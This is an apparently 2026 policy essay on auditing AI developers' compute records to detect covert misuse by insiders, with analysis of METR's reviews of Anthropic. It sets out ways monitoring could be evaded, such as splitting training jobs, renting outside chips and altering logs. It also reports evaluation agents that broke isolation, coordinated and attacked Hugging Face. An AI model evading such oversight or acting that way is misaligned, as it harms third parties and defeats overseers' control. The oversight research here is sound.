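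Even a clear match might not prove a crime. Someone who uses a better model to analyse public information may break the company's rules without breaking securities law. The case would be simpler if the transcripts showed the model searching for confidential files, or if the trader had known about a software flaw that its maker hadn't announced.

### Lobbying

US federal law requires registered lobbyists to report every quarter which issues and bills they worked on and roughly how much was spent, but not whether they used AI. The law also doesn't cover most campaigns that urge the public to write to legislators, and a company with a very persuasive model might well prefer that kind of campaign.

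The filings would still give an auditor names, subjects and dates to compare with the log. If the policy team's use of an unreleased model rose tenfold in the three weeks before a vote on a bill that the company's filing didn't mention, the auditor would want to read the transcripts. If those contained thousands of letters from invented constituents, the company would need to explain them.

Most cases would be less clear, because companies are allowed to lobby and many lobbyists use AI to draft documents. Honest records could establish that the company had used a model nobody else had, but somebody else would have to decide whether that was wrong. The developer could also give the work to an outside firm. The use would then appear under a customer's key, and the auditor would need the contract to connect it to the developer. Early access or an unusually low price for that customer would be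 a reason to look further.

### Government work

A truthful log of government work could be almost blank, because zero data retention would keep a government agency's requests out of it. If the agency ran the model on its own classified computers, the developer might see nothing after handing over the weights, and the chips wouldn't count towards the developer's fleet.

The surveillance scheme in the table would keep about 1,400 chips busy, or 0.7% of the compute that serves customers, which is too little for anyone to notice in the published share. An auditor with totals for each key would see a sharp rise, and a rise shortly before an election would justify questions. But the auditor couldn't tell from the totals whether an agency was reading its citizens' messages or translating foreign newspapers.

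Contracts could supply some of the information missing from the log. The useful details would be any exemption from the developer's usage policy, access to unreleased models or to versions with weaker safeguards, and the names of the offices that hold the access keys. The US government's public contract database leaves out classified contracts, so an auditor would need a security clearance to see them. Officials could refuse to grant one, particularly if they were misusing the model themselves. Legislators with the right to see classified programmes would then be a more realistic check, though they would still need someone to tell them which contract to ask for.

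### What a random sample would catch

Only the 30 random project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's published report would show what anyone was doing. The pool of other research contains 40,000 chips, so a project using 0.1% of it has 40 chips and one using 1% has 400. If a project runs continuously and each report uses a fresh random draw, its chances of appearing at least once are as follows.

| Project | One report | Two reports (four weeks) | 26 reports (a year) |
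|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chips | 3% | 6% | 54% |
| 400 chips | 26% | 45% | over 99% |

A 40-chip project would have about a 3% chance of appearing in one report (1 − 0.999^30) and a 54% chance of appearing over a year (1 − 0.999^780). For the 19-chip trading scheme, the chances would be about 1.4% and 31%. The lobbying campaign, which lasts one week, would have about a 0.3% chance of ever appearing.

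All these figures depend on the developer counting the scheme as other research and on a truthful description exposing it. But "Testing our newest model on financial forecasting" could accurately describe a trading scheme, especially if the owner had written it, so an auditor would need to read some of the transcripts behind each description.

More draws would help, but the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching the 40-chip project in a single report. Drawing accounts would work better than drawing projects in proportion to their compute. If 300 accounts outside research had used unreleased models, drawing 30 at random would give each one a 10% chance of selection, however few chips it used. Over 26 reports, each would have a 94% chance of being selected at least once. Dean and Larsen had no reason to sample accounts, since a small account can't speed up AI research much.

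### What OpenAI's records revealed after the Hugging Face attack

AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

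The incident involved agents in a hacking evaluation, not people with a plot, so it is evidence only about how quickly a developer notices something in its own records. METR, which investigated it in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Counts this detailed suggest that good records existed but nobody read them in time.

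Published compute shares wouldn't have helped, because at the slower rate used above, 1,200 agents would occupy about 240 chips, or 0.02% of the example fleet. A fortnightly report might also have appeared only after OpenAI found out for itself.

Hugging Face had noticed a break-in and said so publicly. But the people on the other side of an insider's trades would not know that anything had happened, and a legislator might never learn who had written a letter. Human plotters would also try harder to look ordinary than the hundreds of agents did. One incident can't establish how long detection usually takes, but a quiet scheme by insiders would probably take much longer than nine days to detect.

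Gaps in monitoring can last even longer. Anthropic disclosed in its second risk report, published in August, that one of its classifiers had an eleven-month gap the company had failed to notice earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer can report honestly and still not know that some of its records are missing.

### Innocent explanations and false alarms

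Most unusual entries in a log would have ordinary causes, and in 2026 the most common was probably that staff were using far more AI. OpenAI valued its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62% from September. The 90th percentile was $23,000, up 105%. An alert for anyone whose use doubled in a month would probably have flagged many of the OpenAI researchers who used agents most.

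Those sums can be converted very roughly into numbers of chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving paying customers for every dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are similar and an H100 costs about $2 an hour, the median researcher kept about 7 chips busy around the clock, and one in ten used 70 or more. A covert project on 40 chips would therefore look like one researcher's normal work.

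Researchers also have good reasons to move compute around. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If teams acted on that preference, compute would shift from experiments to internal inference without anything improper happening. New data centres add idle chips, and the end of a big training run frees tens of thousands at once.

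Safety work can look especially suspicious. OpenAI's documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. An outsider might have seen more compute outside capabilities research, more people with access to models without safeguards, and transcripts full of requests for help with crimes, all of which safety testers need to do their jobs.

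False alarms would also outnumber real ones. Suppose 5,000 accounts use internal models and one belongs to a covert scheme. A test catches the scheme 80% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Each report would produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones, so roughly one flagged account in 60 would belong to the scheme. If the auditor also checked the flagged accounts against trading records, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms would fall to about one every two reports. This works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently.

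Each alarm takes skilled time to resolve. METR's review of Anthropic covered only a few questions about the speed of research, yet the company supplied data for it over about 11 weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the data included spending on agents' inference over time, so at least one developer keeps such figures and can show them to an outsider. A search for covert use would need these spending figures for each account.

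Asking the account's owner is the quickest way to clear up an innocent case, but it would also warn a guilty owner, so the auditor would have to copy the transcripts and trading records first.

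## How the records could be falsified, and how auditors could find out

An auditor can copy transcripts only if the log contains them and nobody has altered it. A compute report could become false in five main ways.

| What makes the report false | Who could do it | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving compute out | Leaders; staff only on a small scale | Chip purchases, electricity use, cloud bills |
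| Moving work to another company's chips | Leaders, or staff who can sign contracts and copy a model | Contracts, payments, the other company's records |
| Putting work in the wrong category | The job's owner, or leaders who set the rules | Code, transcripts, interviews with the team |
| Altering the log | Engineers who run the logging system, or leaders through them | Copies held elsewhere, power readings, whistleblowers |
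| Choosing a favourable conversion between chip types | Leaders and finance staff | Chip counts by type, speed tests |

Dean and Larsen identify seven possible attacks between a job running on a chip and the published percentages, and they worry most about outside compute and misclassified capabilities research. They want to go beyond their basic method because a cap on research would give developers a strong motive to cheat.

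### Checking the total from outside

Leaders could leave compute out of a report by not declaring a data centre or a cloud contract. A few employees might keep a rack of chips off the inventory, but they would struggle to hide a whole data centre. In either case, an auditor could check the reported total against chip purchases, rentals and electricity use.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI had disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI assumed a likely mix of Nvidia chips and converted this capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. It then checked the result against media reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing during the year.

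Anyone can roughly repeat that check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI began 2025 with about 400,000 H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year and could have delivered 7.9 billion GPU-hours. That implies a price of about $2 per GPU-hour, which is plausible for a large customer. If OpenAI had claimed a fleet of only a million, it would have had to explain why each chip needed 1.9 kilowatts.

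The check is less precise for other developers. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, around 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Applying those two shares to OpenAI's fleet gives about 1.2 million and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year and estimates its fleet at a million or more. Estimates this loose could expose a developer that hid half its fleet, but they would miss a hidden 5%.

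Smaller sites are also easier to miss. Epoch AI is fairly sure that xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, but it estimates xAI's total at 600,000 to 700,000 because the company reportedly uses smaller sites elsewhere.

Lawfare argues that large-scale AI development is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Neither argument helps much with detecting a small private project, because 100 chips at 1.1 kilowatts each would use 110 kilowatts, or 0.006% of OpenAI's capacity.

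An auditor with access to the company's buildings could do much better by matching invoices to serial numbers and comparing the electricity meter in each hall with the log. The meters would help with chips reported as idle, which leave no log entries. Suppose 10,000 of the 70,000 chips reported as idle in the example fleet were secretly working. A busy chip uses several times as much power as an idle one, so those chips would add several megawatts, or about half a percent, to the fleet's power use. An auditor could miss that increase on a monthly bill but would probably notice it on the meter for a single hall.

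Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommender systems. Even with an exact count of Google's chips, an auditor would learn little about how many DeepMind used. If the auditor's authority stopped at DeepMind, Google's leaders could move a project to another division without renting compute from outsiders.

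### Work on another company's chips

The top developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long new chips take to install. At least six million were therefore probably doing other work, and a developer could pay to use a few of them.

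At $2 per chip-hour, renting 60,000 chips would cost just over $1 billion a year, which a financial auditor ought to notice. Supply was also tight in 2026, when prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30%, so a buyer of that size would attract attention. But renting 100 chips would cost about $1.8 million a year, which a large developer could easily hide in a consultancy contract.

Staff would find it harder than leaders to run an unreleased model on outside chips, because this requires a copy of the model's weights. Those files are often a terabyte or more, and a developer that takes security seriously will watch for large transfers. A chief executive could describe the transfer as a partnership. The auditor would then need to check that the contract, the payments and the other company's records agree. For example, when Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000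 H100-equivalents, the chips should have moved from xAI's accounts to Anthropic's.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI shares the revenue but doesn't control the machines. Epoch AI estimates that counting this inference might raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. That would be 425,000 to 850,000 H100-equivalents. If a reporting rule covered only machines the developer controls, the auditor would see none of this use.

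Financial auditors already deal with a similar question. Meta is building a data centre in Louisiana through a separate venture, and its auditor, EY, had to judge whether the venture belonged on Meta's balance sheet. That depended on who had the power to direct the activities that most affected the venture's financial performance. EY called this a critical audit matter, meaning an especially difficult judgement that an auditor has to explain to investors.

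Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, nominated EY's explanation for recognition by an advisory group to the US audit regulator, and the group chose it as one of the three most useful of 2025. She argues that investors couldn't check the decision because it depended on private agreements, which EY could read. But she criticised EY for giving too little detail about the venture's structure.

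A compute auditor would need the same access to contracts but a different test of control, because the party that owns a data centre or bears its losses may not decide which jobs run there. A rule could leave less room for argument by counting all compute used on the developer's behalf, whoever owns the chips.

### Splitting a job into pieces

A developer that rents chips could also divide a large training run among several accounts, so that no single job looked big enough to report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid money-laundering checks. They propose a way for cloud companies to detect divided training runs without reading customers' code or data.

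The cloud company would first compare each job's total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines with set limits. A job above all three limits would count as training, and one above only one or two would count as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 reporting threshold, so that the pieces of a divided training run would still be visible.

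The company would then add up the customer's suspicious jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran together while exchanging a lot of data. It would flag the customer for inspection if the combined jobs reached 10^26 operations or ran faster than a set speed. The speed limit would be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. A developer that took that long would fall far behind. Most runs take about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish within 18 months.

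They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that those companies can measure each job, check customers' identities, and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. This sharing is only partly in place.

Disguising training as inference would be difficult under these conditions. A customer could add fake internet traffic, but that can't reduce the number of operations. However, a large, ordinary inference service could also exceed some of the limits, so the cloud company would have to inspect many honest customers. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because so few companies can pay for frontier training.

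Seferis and Fist identify one way to defeat a method that detects training from the traffic between machines. A developer could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Researchers have cut the communication between groups of machines about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist doubt that this would work at the frontier and argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic. They base this on analysis and report no measured detection rates.

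The method works much better against secret training of a frontier model than against a small private project. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three years would take about 10^18 operations a second. That is about 1,060 H100 chips at their peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 800 if the limit is based on four years. A customer using 500 chips would stay below the speed limit but would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations. Retraining a model to have a secret loyalty, which needed 1,000 chips for a week in the earlier example, would be close to the limit.

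The method also examines one customer at a time. If an executive rented chips through three companies, the cloud company would have to discover that the same person controlled all three. Google could avoid the check more easily because it runs its own cloud, so the cloud records wouldn't be independent of the developer.

### Wrong categories and favourable conversions

An auditor who doubted the label on a job could read the code, question team members separately, or rerun part of the job to see whether it produced the recorded result. Rerunning would expose fake code or data, but it wouldn't settle an honest disagreement about whether an experiment counts as safety research.

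An auditor could distinguish that kind of disagreement from cheating by checking whether the disagreements mostly favor the developer. Suppose the developer and the auditor independently classify the same 500 jobs and disagree about 40. If the categories are merely vague, the developer should label about half of the 40 as capabilities research. If it gives at least 30 of them the label that makes its progress look slower, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a thousand. But its staff might lean that way without meaning to, so the result would justify closer inspection, not an accusation.

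*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that broad figures, such as the split between training and inference, can't rule out covert AI development or use. It recommends capturing evidence of individual jobs and looking separately for hidden ones.

Leaders could also make their research look smaller without falsifying any log entries, by choosing a favourable conversion rate between chip types. In the earlier example, this lowered the research share from 60% to 50%. An auditor can prevent this by demanding the number of chips of each type and fixing the rates before the reporting period begins. The rates should come from tests on real workloads, because chips don't always reach the peak speeds that Epoch AI's conversion uses.

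Changing the conversion rate wouldn't help an employee hide a job, because the job would remain in the log with the same owner and the same number of hours.

### Altering the log

The engineers who run a logging system could delete an entry, change its owner, or shorten its hours. Leaders could order them to do this to hide a project, but the engineers would then be witnesses.

The best protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. If the logging system sent the auditor a hash of every entry as it was created, an entry that an engineer later changed would no longer match its hash. The auditor could hold the hashes for months without seeing the transcripts, then ask for the few transcripts that mattered.

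The LessWrong post calls for evidence of this kind, which it describes as "collision-resistant". It assumes the hardest case, in which the two sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. Auditors and developers usually have a friendlier relationship, but a chief executive who wanted to hide a bid for power might have similar resources.

Hashes can't make a log entry true. If an employee runs a job under a colleague's account, or the logging system never records it, the log is false but its hash is still valid. To catch a missing job, the auditor has to compare the log with something the logging engineers don't control, such as power readings or the network traffic between chips. If a chip uses full power for six hours while the log lists it as idle, the discrepancy needs explaining. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that manufacturers would need two to four years to build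 in technology that lets chips prove what code they have run without revealing it.

### How much a 6% error would leave hidden

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could achieve an error of 6%. How much compute a developer could hide within that error depends on what the 6% is a share of.

| If the 6% is a share of | Hidden chips in the example fleet |
|---|---|
| The whole fleet of 1,000,000 | 60,000 |
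| Capabilities research at its normal 640,000 | 38,400 |
| Capabilities research under a 15% cap | 9,000 |

With 60,000 chips, somebody could carry out every scheme in the earlier table at once, including the 10^26-operation training run, and have about 25,000 left. Even 9,000 chips would be more than enough for the retraining, surveillance, trading and lobbying, which together need about 2,400. To get the margin of error below the size of the trading scheme alone, an auditor would have to measure the fleet's compute to within 0.002%, which is unrealistic for any method that works by adding up compute.

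A slowdown could still work despite the same error. Suppose a developer under a 15% cap hid 60,000 chips and used all of them for capabilities research. It would have 210,000 chips instead of 150,000, or 40% more than the cap allowed. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, it would move about 16% faster than a developer that obeyed the cap. It would still move at only about 61% of its normal speed, compared with 52% for the compliant developer.

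The 6% is an estimate, based on argument, of how well future audits would work. Dean and Larsen designed those audits for a developer under pressure to keep pace with competitors. Without a cap, an otherwise honest company would have less reason to cheat, which would make that part of the auditors' work easier, but an individual with a private scheme would have just as much to hide.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

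METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence of how outside checks work in practice. They cover the danger from the models themselves, not compute accounts or misuse by people, so they are useful mainly for showing how the company and the reviewer behaved.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR began the review on 20 August and published it on 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and other private material. It agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the evidence was overstated. Anthropic accepted many of METR's criticisms, and the number of significant issues fell from six in an earlier version of the review to three in the final one.

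METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Nobody seems to have lied, but compute auditors should expect mistakes like this too, and they will miss them if they accept the first answer.

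METR asked Anthropic how it had calculated the growth between its models in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations. Anthropic explained its method and gave further details, but METR couldn't directly verify the estimates, even though it had more access than most outsiders get. Effective compute is harder to check than GPU-hours, which can be compared with invoices and power readings.

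To test the written answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. METR also asked whether anyone had reported concerns internally. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This answer relies on the company's own account of its records.

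METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic review the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says it didn't soften its conclusions. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable and that the public version marked them accurately. In this way, an outside reviewer can tell the public that nothing important is missing without revealing what the company removed.

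METR's second review, in May 2026, was more critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February report in which the company concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that its wording might have affected the results. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

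METR said that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it. METR's updated review still found that the report didn't adequately support the conclusion.

A reviewer found a miscounted survey answer, which suggests that outsiders can catch small errors when they see the underlying data. But the reviewer also had independent evidence about what the model could do. An auditor checking for covert trading would have no comparable evidence unless brokers or investigators supplied it.

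All of this depended on Anthropic's cooperation. When METR published its first review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of the company's claims and that its practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game the review. This seriously limits the review's value as a check on covert exploitation by leaders, who would try to game it.

Access has since widened. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of four developers, drew on the raw reasoning of their internal models. But outside review remains optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, may request an external review of its risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, and he thought it should next time.

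### Interviews, whistleblowers and bad auditors

Interviews would be more useful if auditors chose the people themselves, because people with something to hide don't usually volunteer. Suppose 200 employees handle chips, logs and cloud contracts, and five of them know about a hidden project. An auditor who interviews one employee at random has a 2.5% chance of reaching somebody who knows. With 30 random interviews, the chance is 56%.

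Even the right person may not tell auditors the truth. Auditors are more likely to get it if they ask about facts they can check, such as which racks an engineer worked on last month, and compare the answers with the log. Inventing a consistent story about machines, dates and colleagues is riskier for an engineer than just denying a conspiracy.

Whistleblowers matter most for small projects, where the other evidence is weakest. Electricity bills and chip purchases can reveal that tens of thousands of chips are missing from a company's records, but a project on 100 chips may leave no evidence outside the company except what the people involved know. Those people need a way to reach the auditor directly, because if complaints go through the company's own system first, its leaders may learn of them before the auditor does.

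Auditors can also cheat. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner after finding fabricated audit documents and failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. The firm's public-company clients had to find new auditors, and many had to have their accounts audited again. The National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* (2026) describes one former client, NEXT-ChemX, that did not file an audit opinion on its 2024 accounts until September 2026.

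The same could happen with compute reports, especially if only a few firms understood AI research well enough to audit them and those firms relied on developers for income. A regulator could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose, and have a second firm repeat a sample of the work. The second firm would need the original logs, perhaps more than two years later, and California's five-year rule for keeping safety documents doesn't cover compute logs.

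## What the reports would reveal to competitors, foreign states and governments

An auditor who keeps a developer's original logs for years has material that rival companies, foreign intelligence services and politicians would like to see. The published reports would be much less detailed, but rivals know the business well enough to infer a lot from a percentage. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will voluntarily publish how they allocate compute, because it isn't in their competitive interest. A law that covered every developer would at least require each company's rivals to disclose too.

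### What a rival could infer

Totals of computing power would reveal the least, because outsiders such as Epoch AI already estimate the largest fleets. An audited total would mostly replace a rough estimate with a more accurate figure.

Shares can reveal much more, depending on the categories. Suppose the example developer, with its million H100-equivalents, reported its training share every two weeks. If the share rose from 10% to 30%, stayed there for seven reports and then fell back, rivals could infer that about 200,000 extra chips had spent 14 weeks on a large training run. At the speed assumed earlier for real training runs, that comes to about 6.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly seven times the threshold in California's law. Rivals would also know when the run had ended, to within two weeks, and could start preparing for a launch. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that compute figures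 could alert competitors to a new training run "well before release".

Dean and Larsen's report would not reveal the same run because it counts both training and experiments as capabilities research. Moving 200,000 chips from one to the other would leave that category at 64%. The broad category protects an honest developer's plans, but it would also let an executive's private training run go unnoticed.

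By contrast, the Institute for Progress wants a figure for each stage of training, which could reveal a change of strategy. If a developer moved chips from pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, to reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets graded, rivals would conclude that reinforcement learning had become the better investment. They could copy the decision without knowing the technique behind it.

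Rivals could also learn about costs. If a developer's revenue doubled on the same fleet while the share of compute serving customers stayed at 19%, rivals would infer that it had raised its prices or found a much cheaper way to run its models. Anthropic's S-1 already allows a rough version of this calculation, but only for six months at a time.

The reports would also reveal how fast AI is automating research. Charnock and colleagues note that when compute and staff shift towards internal use of models, AI is probably taking over more of the research. Rivals could estimate this pace by reversing Tadepalli's argument, which inferred the growth in Anthropic's research compute from its researchers' productivity. If chip prices had held steady, a doubling of research compute would suggest that researchers had become about twice as productive.

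Project descriptions reveal the most per line. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, each developer would publish about 780 of them a year. Competitors would learn about an unannounced product from a line such as "testing whether our model refuses dangerous instructions when it controls laboratory robots". The plan limits the damage by drawing no descriptions from capabilities research, where the most valuable secrets are. A developer could also write vaguely, but then its descriptions wouldn't help anyone spot a mislabelled project.

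The figures that would help most against covert trading or lobbying are less sensitive than any of these. If a rival learned that 300 accounts outside research had used unreleased models, it would find out only that the company has such models, which everyone already assumes. Commercial secrecy is therefore a stronger argument against detailed reports on research than against reports on who uses the models for other purposes.

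### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence of what a developer will let the public see. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. The data included benchmark scores for internal models and the history of Anthropic's algorithmic improvements in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also included figures for training compute, headcount, code and spending on AI agents, along with surveys of how much faster staff thought AI made them. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026)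 reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

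| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | The same kind of index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The index, including those models |
| The same analysis under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The index |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2 times | All the evidence, including what the public can't see |
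| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | About 12 times | How much faster employees felt at their own work |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's staff didn't all agree on the overall judgement, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The staff polls measure something different, since someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for the chips to run them. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

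METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It thought other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them. Anthropic's staff had no settled view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months, although its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

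The assessment also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version, released in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

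According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

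Anthropic's published wording left readers more reassured than the private version would have, though it contained no false number. With estimates this uncertain, 1.97 and 2 are practically the same, and "not yet" was a defensible description of the central estimate. The sentence might have passed an ordinary accuracy check. METR could object to it only because it had read both versions, and it did so more than two months after the report.

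### What Anthropic removed, and its reasons

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

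Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, defended the decision on the day METR published, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR.

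The commercial reason is ordinary, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. The safety reason is plausible, since a rival could probably use a history of which algorithmic improvements had worked. But a company's methods become more useful to others as its research speeds up. This strengthens its case for hiding them, so the public would see least when it had most reason to look. Readers also can't see what Anthropic removed, so they can't judge whether it removed only what would help a competitor.

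METR didn't endorse the redactions, and said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together, so another expert might have read it differently. Tadepalli disputes METR's figure of 80%, but had to do so without seeing the hidden evidence.

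The public version discussed three unreleased models under codenames and gave the months in which their training ended, the latest being September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Charnock and colleagues had worried that compute figures would reveal this kind of information. Anthropic could have removed the dates but didn't, so it evidently cared more about protecting its methods than its timetable. Developers could probably report the timing and size of finished training runs without giving away much that they care about.

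Anthropic has been more relaxed about other subjects. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument about models that behave badly when the stakes are high. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a review of how models behave would presumably be less useful to a competitor than a review of how the company builds them.

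The terms have since changed for some of METR's work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement. Under the new terms, Anthropic would have struggled to remove figures for headcount or spending on agents, unless it interpreted "architecture" very broadly.

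Less formal arrangements offer weaker protection against a company with something to hide. In METR's joint assessment of four developers earlier in 2026, no company could block the final publication, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. A developer whose leaders were misusing its models could have left without anyone outside learning that it had taken part. The November assessment had a similar weakness. Anthropic could decline requests, and the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, a label that could easily be applied to a chief executive's private project.

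### Whether disclosure feeds a race

Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal could put pressure on competitors. A developer that learns a rival has suddenly moved much more compute into internal AI research may feel compelled to do the same. As with other sensitive figures, they recommend giving the public a summary and giving auditors and regulators the numbers.

METR's assessment tests this remedy fairly well, since the public got a summary and Anthropic kept the details private. This protected the company's methods but did much less to ease the race, because learning that Anthropic had doubled its pace could be enough to make a rival's chief executive speed up, even without knowing how Anthropic did it. Normalising the figure wouldn't help either, since an index that climbs from 100 to 200 is as alarming as a count of chips. Only withholding the summary would remove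 the signal, but the public would then lose the most important finding.

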